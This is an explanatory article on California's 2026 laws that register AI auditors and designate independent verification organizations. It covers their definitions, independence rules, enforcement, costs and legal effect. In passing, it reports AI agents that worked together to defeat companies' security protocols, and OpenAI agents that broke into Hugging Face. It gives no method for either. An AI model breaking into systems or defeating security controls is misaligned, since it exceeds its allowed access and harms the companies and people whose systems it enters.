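# How California's 2026 AI auditor laws fit the state's frontier AI regulation

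## What California enacted and what an AI audit is

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on artificial intelligence (AI) auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a public registry of AI auditors, the outside firms or individuals that assess AI systems for others, and sets rules for their work. Under Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), the state will designate some auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risks as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). Neither law regulates AI developers directly, but other California statutes do, chiefly SB 53, the 2025 safety law for developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models, and Adam's Law, a 2026 act that protects children who use companion chatbots.

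In a statement on the signing, reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), Newsom said that "recent incidents" had reinforced the case for developing and deploying AI "with meaningful safeguards to protect the public". Nine days later, the preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave more specific background for the two laws: apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. Newsom also called on the federal government to pass national rules.

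Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, also justified the law by citing the governor's expert panel on AI, which reported in June 2025. His office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says the law puts into effect one of the panel's main recommendations. Industry split over the two bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a California-only auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do.

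Under these two laws, California lists AI auditors and picks out the expert ones, but neither law orders anyone to hire them. Section 8898.4(a)(3) of the enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), provides that the law does not require any developer, deployer or operator of AI to engage an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit. The omission was deliberate, since McNerney's office itself calls the framework "voluntary". StateScoop nevertheless wrote of "new audit requirements", and the headline on Ramos's report, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, gave the same impression.

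Accounting works in much the same way. California licenses accountants, but the licensing statute does not require businesses to have their books audited. Federal securities law requires that of companies listed on a stock exchange. The two AI laws likewise regulate auditors and leave it to other statutes to require audits. Adam's Law requires chatbot operators to undergo an independent audit. SB 53 puts duties on frontier developers but does not require them to be audited. A company may still choose to have an audit, perhaps because a large customer insists on one or because it could help in court. Under SB 813, an audit done to a standard identified under that law is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

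### What an auditor does

Both laws use the term "covered AI audit". CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), where the news organization reproduces the enacted text, defines it as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" for an AI system or model that are necessary for compliance with state law. An internal control is a procedure or system a company uses to make sure it follows a rule or its own policy.

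A developer might have a rule that a named officer must approve each model before release. An auditor would normally begin by assessing whether the rule, as designed, could achieve its purpose if everyone followed it. The auditor would check whether the rule covers updates to old models as well as new models, who signs when the officer is away, and whether an engineer can release a model without the signature.

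Then the auditor checks whether people followed it. The auditor would naturally start with a complete list of the year's releases, preferably from the release software's log, because a folder of approvals would omit any release that nobody had approved. For each release, the auditor looks for a signature dated before the release. Suppose the log shows twelve releases, and the officer signed eleven on time but was two days late for one. The late signature is a deficiency. The audit report would describe it and might propose a remedy, such as having the software block each release until the officer has signed.

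None of this work establishes whether the twelve models were safe. That requires testing the models themselves. A test of what a model can do is called a capability evaluation. An evaluator might give the model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. The results could be alarming or reassuring regardless of whether the company's paperwork is in order. The audit and the evaluation overlap if the company's rule requires the officer to read the evaluation results before signing. The auditor then has to find out whether the evaluation took place and whether the officer received the results in time. A demanding auditor would also want to know whether the evaluation was any good, and judging that takes much of an evaluator's skill.

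An earlier version of SB 813 defined a covered AI audit as an assessment of whether a system or model "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" for compliance with state law, according to the drafting history in CalMatters. Lawmakers replaced that wording with the language about internal controls, so the enacted definition requires a judgment about the company's arrangements instead of the AI itself. An IVO must still show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and models to be designated, but the definition of an audit no longer includes such an assessment.

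A company's own risk assessment differs from both because the developer's staff carry it out. They write down what could go wrong with a model, how likely and how bad it would be, and what they intend to do about it. In the example, the officer might rely on that document when deciding whether to approve a release. An auditor normally checks that the staff produced the assessment when the rule required it and had evidence for what they wrote, rather than writing a second one. Such a check is worth little if the same staff do it, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, argued. Ramos quotes her as saying, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework".

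An audit under these laws is also much weaker than a government inspection. An inspector is a public official who can usually legally compel a company to provide documents or entry, and who reports to an authority that can impose a penalty. An AI auditor is a private party, normally chosen and paid by the company under audit (the auditee). Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 gives auditors the power to compel anything, so they see only what the company lets them see, although a registered auditor must record any material gaps in access. The report goes to the auditee, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to send a copy to the state. If the developer in the example received a report about its late signature, it could fix the problem or ignore the report, and no official would learn of it unless another statute required disclosure.

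The definition also limits covered AI audits to controls that are necessary for compliance with *state law*. If the approval rule appears only in a staff handbook, and no California statute depends on it, an audit of that rule is probably not covered. That changes if the company is a large frontier developer and has put the rule in its frontier AI framework, the safety document that SB 53 requires such developers to publish and comply with. Breaking the rule may then mean breaking the law, and the same signature check falls within the definition. An audit against a private contract or another state's statute is not covered unless the same control is also needed to comply with California law.

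### The public bodies

Most of the new work falls to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which houses the Department of Technology. GovOps will run the registry, set the fees and take complaints about auditors. It can investigate an auditor and, after notice and a chance to fix the problem, remove the auditor from the registry. It will also write the criteria and application requirements for IVOs. According to the bill history reproduced by CalMatters, earlier drafts of SB 813 assigned designation to the Attorney General and later to a new commission, before the Legislature settled on GovOps. All these powers are over auditors, and neither law has GovOps inspect AI companies itself.

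The Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, can take companies to court. The office enforces the civil penalty for breaches of SB 53, according to a signing announcement by the Governor of California (2025). GovOps can refer a registered auditor who has broken AB 1405 to the Attorney General. Under Adam's Law, the office also receives audit findings about chatbot operators, according to a California State Senate press release issued before that law was signed. Those audits are closer to an inspection than the ones described above because a public enforcer gets the results, although a private auditor does the checking.

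Under SB 53, frontier AI companies and members of the public can report potential critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The two auditor laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, give the office no specific task. So if a model caused a serious incident after an auditor had found a fault in the developer's controls, the incident report would go to the office while the audit report stayed with the developer, and nothing in either law would bring the two together.

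The fourth body is the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses and regulates accountants. It has a role because accounting firms already test internal controls and are obvious candidates to perform AI audits. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants meet several of its requirements by following their own professional standards. If GovOps determines that an accountant in good standing has violated the law, it must notify the board, which investigates and reports back.

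### Four statutes and their dates

The two auditor laws need to be read alongside the statutes that set the requirements auditors check. SB 53 covers developers that use a very large amount of computing power to train their models, and Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025) notes that those with annual revenue above $500 million have to disclose more. Adam's Law, which CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) lists as Chapter 190 of the 2026 statutes, applies to operators of companion chatbots. The bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* defines a "child safety audit" as an independent assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" needed to comply with that law. The definition of a covered AI audit has almost the same wording, so an audit under Adam's Law seems clearly to be the kind of work that AB 1405 regulates.

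| Statute | Subject | Whom it binds | Main start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 (2026, Chapter 178) | Registry of AI auditors and rules for their work | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit | January 1, 2029 |
| SB 813 (2026, Chapter 179) | Designation of IVOs | GovOps, and the auditors it designates | January 1, 2028 (deadline for the criteria) |
| SB 53 (2025) | Safety disclosure and incident reporting for frontier models | Frontier developers, with fuller duties for large ones | January 2026 |
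| Adam's Law (SB 1119 of 2026, Chapter 190) | Protection of children who use companion chatbots | Operators of companion chatbots | January 1, 2027 (general date for 2026 statutes; particular duties may start later) |

SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026, but the ban on unregistered auditors begins three years later. Until then, anyone may sell an audit of a developer's compliance with SB 53 without registering or following AB 1405's rules on independence.

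In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). GovOps can open the registry and publish the IVO criteria early because the statutory dates for both are deadlines. But AB 1405 fixes the ban's first day as January 1, 2029, and an executive order cannot bring a statutory date forward.

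The same order convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. On November 18 the governor released the resulting report, which GovOps developed in consultation with those experts and the Office of Emergency Services. It recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing and verification at every stage from training to deployment. This would add the requirement to hire an auditor that the September laws left out, but only the Legislature can enact it. In a statement collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly with lawmakers, beginning in January 2027, to put "independent verification" into law.

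## AB 1405: the registry and the rules for auditors

Lawmakers rewrote most of AB 1405 five days before the final votes. Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill in February 2025 and the Assembly passed it that June, 62 to 4, but the Senate Appropriations Committee then held it for almost a year. Senators amended it on the floor on August 25, 2026, according to the bill history on CalMatters. Both houses approved the new text on August 30, 29 to 10 in the Senate and 60 to 6 in the Assembly. No committee heard the final version, so most of the official analysis describes a noticeably different bill. The enacted text forms sections 11549.80 to 11549.86 of the Government Code.

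### What counts as a covered AI audit

The ban on unregistered auditors applies only to covered AI audits. The definition of that term begins "an audit conducted to assess", but the chapter doesn't define "audit". An outside firm that tests a company's controls and writes a report is clearly conducting one. A law firm that reviews the same controls and gives confidential advice does much the same work, but it is debatable whether it must register.

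The audit has to assess internal controls, processes or systems "implemented for an AI system or model". "Implemented" suggests that these must already exist. The definition therefore covers an auditor who checks a year of approvals under a developer's approval procedure, but probably not a consultant who comments on a draft of that procedure before the developer adopts it. The AI need not be a frontier model. California defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which covers a program that ranks job applicants as well as a large language model.

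The last phrase, "necessary for compliance with state law", is harder to apply. Many statutes set a goal and let the company choose how to reach it. Suppose a law requires reasonable security, and a developer decides that two employees must approve any copying of a model. A different control might have satisfied the law equally well, so this one isn't strictly necessary. Few controls would qualify on that reading. It seems more natural to ask whether the company relies on the control to comply, and GovOps can settle the question by regulation.

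Read literally, the ban would also stop a developer's internal audit department from checking the developer's own compliance. The ban applies to any "person", but the registry is open only to AI auditors, and the chapter defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses an AI system or model "on behalf of a third party". An internal department therefore could not register. An Assembly analysis of the final bill, which CalMatters reproduces, likewise states that a registered auditor would have to perform "any audit conducted to assess compliance with state law". Lawmakers can hardly have meant to outlaw internal auditing, but it would help if GovOps confirmed that it is allowed.

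Every version before August 25, 2026 had a much narrower definition, which covered only audits of AI systems or models that a state statute required an independent third party to perform. The Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2025 analysis stated that "no such auditing requirements exist". The Legislature was then considering bills that would create them, including Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 on automated decision systems. Unless one of those bills passed, there would have been no audits to regulate when the registry opened.

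Under the final definition, an audit no longer has to be required by law. SB 53 does not require developers to hire a firm to check whether they follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, but a firm hired to do so will have to register. Under the old wording, it would not have had to. The new definition is narrower in one respect, because it includes only work on controls, processes and systems, while the old one would have included compulsory audits of the AI system itself, such as tests for discriminatory results. It is therefore unclear whether capability evaluations count.

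Neither of the two auditor bills forces AI companies to hire an auditor, but an auditor has to register even when all its clients hired it by choice. Some supporters still described the scheme as optional. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (Deb, 2026), written in June 2026 for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment organization, called the bills a "two-tiered, voluntary framework", apparently meaning registration and, above it, designation as an IVO.

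### Registration and standards

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and files its business name, contact details, any relevant certifications and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also lists the California laws or regulations under which it conducts covered AI audits. These lists may be the most useful part of the registry because they will show how many firms offer audits under each law, such as SB 53 or Adam's Law. But auditors compile the lists themselves, and GovOps has no duty to check that a firm is competent in each field it lists.

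The auditor must also file a standard operating procedure, a written account of how the auditor works. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor applies, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization or the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. If the auditor claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid, it must describe the basis for the claim. It may redact trade secrets, and GovOps publishes the rest. The auditor has 90 days to update the entry after a material change.

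The stricter 2025 text would have required an auditor to describe its protocols in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether its audits met recognized industry standards, and to file documents supporting its claims. A firm can now probably comply by naming its standards and briefly explaining why it trusts its methods.

Auditors can join the registry without passing an examination or showing experience. In April 2025 the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis compared the planned program to a list of auditors who had agreed to follow good practice, with no evaluation by the state, and that comparison is still accurate. The registry must carry a prominent notice that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by California. But auditors must display their registration numbers on all advertising for covered AI audits, and some customers will probably mistake an official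 number for state approval.

A registered auditor must follow widely recognized industry standards that suit the system or model, "to the extent appropriate standards are available", a qualification senators added in August 2026. Where no suitable standard exists, this duty requires little, but the auditor must still assign people who together have the knowledge and skills for the job.

### The audit report

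The auditor must give the auditee a report with at least six elements:

1. the scope and objectives of the audit;
2. the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis;
3. for each deficiency, measures that would reasonably address it, if appropriate;
4. whether the auditee has put in place and followed its internal safety standards and protocols, so far as they fall within the scope;
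5. the limitations of the audit, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
6. a signed and dated statement that the auditor conducted the audit in accordance with the chapter.

For the developer with one late signature among twelve releases, the report would give the year's release approvals as its scope, set out the twelve dates and list the late signature, perhaps with a remedy, under the third element. It would record under the fourth that the company had an approval rule and broke it once.

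The fifth element would matter most if the developer had refused to hand over its release log. Without the log, the auditor cannot know whether there was a thirteenth release that nobody approved, and the report has to disclose that gap. But the auditor and the client normally agree on the scope. If they leave out updates to older models, the omission is not a gap "within the scope", and a reader would notice it only by reading the first element carefully.

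The list does not include an overall opinion on whether the company complies with the law. The 2025 version came closer to requiring one, since the auditor had to explain any steps the company could take to comply with state law. An auditor may still offer an opinion, or it may report only its findings and leave the legal conclusion to the client.

The auditee may be the only reader of an audit report, since the state does not automatically receive a copy. GovOps could obtain one while investigating a complaint against the auditor. The auditor must keep everything it gave the auditee, and the documents behind its results, for at least ten years. If a model caused serious harm in 2033, a court could order the auditor to produce a report from 2029, as long as someone knew about the audit.

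### Independence, job offers and whistleblowers

An auditor may not accept an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself disqualify an auditor, so companies can still choose and pay their own auditors. The chapter does not limit the share of income an auditor can earn from one client, or the number of consecutive years it can audit the same company. An auditor that depended on one developer for most of its revenue might fail the general test, but it would be the first to judge whether it did.

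The more concrete rule against self-review bars an auditor from evaluating anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee. For example, a firm that wrote a developer's release procedure in March cannot audit that procedure in October. If the firm had only given the developer tax advice, this rule would not prevent the audit, though the general test still might.

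Other rules deal with people who move between auditors and auditees. A firm may not assign a person to an audit if, during the previous 12 months, that person worked for the auditee and had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the subject of the audit. A developer's former release manager would therefore have to wait a year, while the rule would not affect a former payroll clerk. Individuals may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while they are taking part in the audit, but this restriction ends as soon as their part does.

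The August 2026 amendments loosened some of these rules and tightened others.

| Subject | Text of July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the auditee | Prohibited until 12 months after the audit | Prohibited only during participation in the audit |
| Past employment by the auditee | Bars the auditor for 12 months | Bars an individual for 12 months, if the job involved the subject of the audit |
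| Financial interest in the auditee | Any interest prohibited, apart from payment for the audit | Prohibited if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Review of the auditor's own work | No specific rule | Prohibited |
| Gaps in evidence or access | No specific rule | Must appear in the report |
| False statements in the report | Knowing material misrepresentation prohibited | No specific rule |
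| The auditee's confidential information | Disclosure allowed only in listed cases | No specific rule |

Losing the 12-month job ban is probably the most important of these changes. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next month has a reason to be lenient with it now. Losing the ban on knowing misrepresentation matters less, because the auditor must still exercise impartial judgment and sign a statement that it followed the chapter, and general fraud law still applies. Without a confidentiality rule, the auditor's contract with the client will determine what the auditor can disclose, and AI developers will probably insist on strict terms.

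The chapter also protects whistleblowers, but only those who report violations by the auditor. An audit firm may not prevent an employee from going to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or GovOps with information that gives reasonable cause to believe the firm is breaking AB 1405. It also may not retaliate against the employee or use an employment contract to keep the employee quiet.

AB 1405 does not protect a junior auditor who conducts a flawless audit, discovers that the developer ignored a dangerous test result, and reports the developer. The auditor would have to rely on general law, such as section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. A coalition of industry groups cited the same section in 2025 when it argued that the bill's whistleblower rules were unnecessary.

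### The route for licensed accountants

AB 1405 treats accountants who follow their professional standards as having satisfied its rules on independence and on the contents of the report. This applies to people licensed by the California Board of Accountancy or otherwise authorized to practice public accountancy in the state, and to firms with a permit from the board. The standards are the California Accountancy Act and its regulations, and the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a private professional body. Attestation is work in which an accountant examines something against stated criteria and reports the result.

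An accountant's report must still address the subject matter that AB 1405 requires, so a reader should find the same topics in a different format. Accountants who take this separate route must still register, pay the fee, file the same information, keep records for ten years and print their registration numbers in advertisements. The official summary at the head of the bill is misleading because it describes an exemption from rules on "reporting information to the agency". In the operative text, the exemption concerns the report to the auditee.

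The text does not make clear how GovOps determines that an accountant has violated the chapter before it notifies the board. The agency's general power to investigate auditors applies "except as provided" in the paragraphs on accountants, which leave the investigation to the board.

The board had opposed an earlier version of the bill, predicting inconsistencies in who could perform the audits and how, and overlapping oversight of auditors. The separate route reduces the overlap by leaving the job of disciplining accountants mostly to the board, but it probably adds to the inconsistency, since two firms auditing the same control under the same statute may now work under different rules.

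### What the state does

GovOps may set fees no higher than the reasonable cost of running the program. It issues each auditor a number and publishes the number with the auditor's filing. Anyone can submit a misconduct report on the GovOps website. GovOps must keep these reports for as long as the auditor stays registered plus ten years, and share them with other agencies where enforcement requires. The chapter does not list misconduct reports among the things GovOps must publish, so a company choosing an auditor may see a description of the auditor's services but not the complaints against it.

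After receiving a complaint, GovOps may investigate but does not have to. It can obtain the information it reasonably needs to decide whether the auditor broke the rules. Before GovOps removes an auditor, the auditor can fix the problem and contest the removal. GovOps can also refer the case to enforcement authorities other than the Attorney General.

The chapter does not provide for routine inspections of auditors' work, so most enforcement will probably begin with a complaint. Few people will be able to make a good one, because outsiders don't normally see the report and an auditee that received a lenient audit has little reason to object. The main exception is the auditor's own employees, so the whistleblower rules are likely to matter more than their short text suggests.

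### Auditing without registration

The chapter contains no penalty for an auditor who never registers. Its enforcement section deals with registered auditors, who can be removed from the registry.

Other California statutes appear to fill the gap. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16240* contains a general rule making it a misdemeanor to practice, offer or advertise an occupation without a registration that "any law of this state" requires. AB 1405 makes registration a condition of selling covered AI audits, so the rule seems to apply to unregistered auditors. Counsel Stack's *California § 19* gives the default punishment for a misdemeanor as up to six months in county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

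The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers could also bring a civil case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats an unlawful business practice as a form of unfair competition. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 17206*, the civil penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation. These lawyers might argue that every unlawful audit or advertisement is a separate violation, but the total could still be small compared with the price of auditing a large developer. The same penalty could apply to registered auditors who break AB 1405, so the Attorney General could seek it after a referral from GovOps.

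No court can test these arguments on AI auditors before the ban begins in 2029. The arguments also concern only the auditor. AB 1405 does not prohibit a company from hiring an unregistered auditor, and it leaves open whether that auditor's report would have any legal value.

### Start date and cost

The 2025 versions of the bill would have required auditors to enroll starting January 1, 2027. When the bill reached the Senate floor in August 2026, that would have left GovOps about four months to build the system. The amendments moved the enrollment date to 2029. The two extra years also give auditors time to develop standards, although the chapter does not require anyone to do so.

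GovOps estimated the cost of an earlier version of the bill. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) puts this estimate at $5 million to $10 million a year, paid from the state's General Fund and a special fund that holds auditors' fees. A few months earlier, the Assembly Appropriations Committee had reported the same range as the *initial* cost of software, data processing and staff, and expected that fees might cover or offset the running costs. Over ten years, the Senate's version would total $50 million to $100 million, several times what the Assembly's wording implies.

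Analyses of the August 2026 text repeated the annual figure without revising it, although the amendments had made GovOps responsible for investigating auditors and had brought voluntary audits into the registry. If the program cost $5 million a year and fees had to cover all of it, each of 100 registered auditors would pay $50,000 a year. With 20 auditors, each would pay $250,000, which would probably deter small firms from registering. The General Fund may therefore have to cover much of the program's cost.

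### The dispute over standards

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that the bill was premature. They said California would require audits before comprehensive standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight existed, and that the audits would be costly and inconsistent, according to the Senate Appropriations analysis on CalMatters. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of a July 2025 hearing, quotes the Chamber's representative as warning that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust".

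Part of this objection was mistaken, because no version of AB 1405 required companies to be audited. The point about standards was much stronger. Even the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to conduct an AI audit or which professional standards should apply. Two auditors could therefore follow the law, test the same control and reach opposite conclusions.

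In 2025, the Business Software Alliance preferred impact assessments, in which a company studies the effects of its own system, to outside audits. By 2026 it was objecting to any general framework for AI auditors, arguing that different risks call for different remedies and that an independent audit may not be the right one. AB 1405 avoids some of this problem by leaving audit requirements to other statutes.

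Supporters replied that the field was new but already existed. In its analysis, the Assembly privacy committee cited New York City, where a 2021 law requiring audits of hiring software had given rise to firms such as Holistic AI and Babl. The committee also noted that auditors could borrow established methods, including one from safety-critical industries in which a company must support each safety claim with an argument and evidence. New York's experience suggests that auditors appear when a law creates demand for them, but a firm that can test hiring software for bias may know very little about how a frontier developer guards against cyberattacks or biological weapons.

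The committee's better argument was that developers who test their own systems also lack a common standard, and the public sees even less of their work. Its analysis cited an airline booking system that American Airlines extended to other carriers in the 1980s. An audit found that the system always put American's flights at the top of the results, even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president defended this to Congress, saying it was why the company had built the system. An outside auditor can catch that kind of bias without a detailed standard.

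Supporters also compared AI audits with financial ones. Citizen Portal reports that at the 2025 hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said business would not work without audited financial statements. The comparison also supports the critics' case, because financial auditors check a company's books against detailed accounting rules that AI auditors do not yet have. The August amendments narrowed this difference somewhat, since an auditor of controls can at least start from the statute and the company's own written policies, and accountants already know how to test whether people followed a procedure.

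Judging whether a procedure is good enough is much harder. In a 2024 report quoted in the Senate's analyses, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised evaluators without agreed standards to "show their work". The published operating procedures will show a little of that work, but the amendments reduced the detail that auditors must provide. GovOps may add professional standards on independence, competence and conduct, but AB 1405 does not require it to develop a method for the audits.

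## SB 813: how the state will designate verification organizations

AB 1405 lets firms join the registry without showing that they are competent. SB 813 (Government Code sections 8898 to 8898.4) creates a second status, the IVO, for AI auditors that GovOps has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for that assessment.

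### What GovOps must write by 2028

By January 1, 2028, GovOps must develop application requirements, criteria for deciding who qualifies, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The chaptered text on GovBuddy requires applicants to submit their qualifications, information that addresses the criteria, and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use. They must also supply any documents GovOps needs to check the application. An organization that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore have to describe its tests in advance and support its claims about its staff.

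The chapter sets no date for the first designation. GovOps could meet its deadline by publishing its criteria at the end of 2027, then designate nobody until much later. The chapter also doesn't specify how long a designation lasts. Under the bill's early versions, designations would have expired after three years, and the state could have charged applicants fees. The enacted chapter has no fee provision.

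The procedures for suspension and termination must take six things into account:

- failures to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

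Cybersecurity matters because an evaluator may have access to an unreleased model, or hold test results that would help someone misuse it. The item on misrepresentation covers false statements in audit reports, which AB 1405's final text does not specifically prohibit. But SB 813 has no equivalent of AB 1405's complaints page, and it does not expressly let GovOps demand records from an IVO it suspects of misconduct. GovOps could require IVOs to provide records on request as part of its criteria, and it would probably need to.

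### Expertise, payment and independence

GovOps must first look at existing standards and good practice when it develops the criteria, including those of government agencies, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. It must then consider, "at a minimum", whether an IVO can assess risks and identify suitable metrics, has staff or contractors with "sufficient" technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and stays independent of the companies it assesses. The chapter does not define "sufficient" expertise, so GovOps will have to decide whether, for example, a team of cybersecurity specialists may assess biological risks.

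All four criteria apply to "an AI system or model in operation". On a strict reading, GovOps does not have to consider whether an applicant can assess a model before release, when assessing a frontier model would often be most useful. This wording probably does little harm, because a model that a developer is testing or using internally is arguably already in operation, and GovOps can add criteria.

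An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. A developer could pay a flat $300,000 if similar work costs about that much, but not $250,000 plus a $50,000 bonus for a finding that the model is safe. The rule does not stop a developer that dislikes the finding from hiring a different IVO the following year.

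The August 24, 2026 version of the bill was stricter, requiring an IVO to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it was assessing. That wording might have excluded almost any evaluator with a large paying client. On August 26 lawmakers deleted the word "financial" and added the rule on market rates, according to the marked-up versions on CalMatters. An Assembly analysis of the final text still describes IVOs as "financially independent", but an IVO could now earn most of its income from one developer if GovOps was satisfied that the money did not affect its judgment.

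A recent investigation shows why these criteria may be hard to apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The credits were not a fee, and nothing suggests that they depended on METR's findings. But an evaluator that needs a company's free computing or its model to carry out an investigation has some operational dependence on that company, and GovOps will have to decide how much dependence to allow.

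### Working groups and annual reports

GovOps must consult "as appropriate" with auditors, IVOs, universities, AI companies, consumer and labor groups, other public agencies and standards bodies. It must also convene working groups to help identify standards and to develop the procedures and criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, presumably so that no single company dominates. GovOps then reports the groups' findings to the Legislature, but the chapter sets no separate deadline for that report.

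The engineers will bring knowledge that GovOps lacks, but they will also advise on who may assess their employers. The chapter has no conflict-of-interest rule for working group members. The January 2026 version barred members of the planned state commission from working for AI developers or directly owning shares in them.

Each IVO must report to GovOps and the Legislature every year, starting no earlier than 12 months after its designation. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods, describes changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and updates the information in its application. The IVO may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

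These reports will describe to lawmakers how an IVO works but not what it found. An IVO does not have to name its clients, say how many assessments it carried out, or disclose whether any model failed. The January 2026 version would have required the annual report to include combined results, the fixes the IVO prescribed, and whether developers made them.

### What section 8898.4 rules out

Under the first clause of section 8898.4(a), SB 813 does not make a company liable *solely* because it missed a standard. A person suing the company must still prove the ordinary elements of a claim, such as carelessness and harm. Because the clause says "solely," it does not rule out using the failure as one piece of evidence among others.

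Under the second clause, the chapter is not a state recommendation or endorsement of any AI system or model, and GovOps must post a similar notice on its website. The disclaimer does not extend to the IVOs, since designation under SB 813 is a judgment by the state that an organization has expertise. AB 1405's registry, by contrast, must warn readers that California does not endorse the auditors it lists. Companies will almost certainly advertise that an IVO has assessed their models, and customers could easily mistake this for state approval of the models.

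The third clause keeps audits and the hiring of IVOs voluntary, but only under SB 813 itself. Another statute could require an assessment by an IVO, and so could a contract with a hospital, an insurer or a state agency. The fourth clause, on whether an IVO has to do compliance audits, affects how the two auditor laws relate.

### An audit as evidence in court

Section 8898.4(b) concerns lawsuits over harm from AI. Suppose in 2030 a criminal uses a developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to cancel two days of surgery. The hospital sues the developer for negligence, arguing that the developer released the model with weak safeguards against hacking. The developer answers that an outside firm had audited its release controls four months earlier under a standard GovOps had identified.

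The fact that the audit took place is then "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the jury could still decide for either side. The developer can offer it as evidence of reasonable care, subject to the judge's usual power to exclude evidence that would mislead the jury or waste time. The hospital can respond by showing that the auditor checked only whether an officer had signed each release, not whether the model could hack, or that the developer changed the model after the audit. If the audit report described a deficiency that the developer ignored, the report could become the hospital's best evidence.

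Courts would probably have admitted such evidence anyway. The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of trial lawyers, objected to an earlier version of the bill on the grounds that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The words "not conclusive" may therefore matter more than the rest of the clause, because they prevent a company from treating an audit as a complete defense.

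Under the clause, the audit can come from a registered auditor that is not a designated IVO, so designation brings no formal advantage in court, though a jury might find an IVO more convincing. The audit also does not have to concern the system that caused the harm, because the August 24 amendments removed the words "on the system or model". An audit of a company's general procedures now qualifies, although one with no connection to the harmful model should carry little weight.

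The chapter is much less clear about which standards count. GovOps must "identify and consider" existing standards while writing the IVO criteria, but the chapter does not require it to publish a list of them. A developer might argue that GovOps had identified an international standard simply by reading it. The Business Software Alliance (2026) objected to this gap in a letter to McNerney, pointing out that the bill did not specify who identifies a standard, by what process, or how a court should decide whether the standard fits the case.

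The same letter warned that companies would buy audits to defend themselves before a jury. It asked lawmakers to specify that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The enacted text has no such provision, so the hospital's lawyers could point out that the developer chose not to get an audit when its competitors had them. Developers may therefore feel pressure to hire an auditor even without a legal duty to do so.

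### Four versions of the bill

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. On March 26, 2025, McNerney replaced that text with the first AI version. The Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which would certify AI models and applications. A defendant sued over an injury or property damage would not be liable if the AI was certified at the time, unless the misconduct was intentional. In the hospital's case, a certificate would have defeated the negligence claim even if the developer had ignored warnings about the model.

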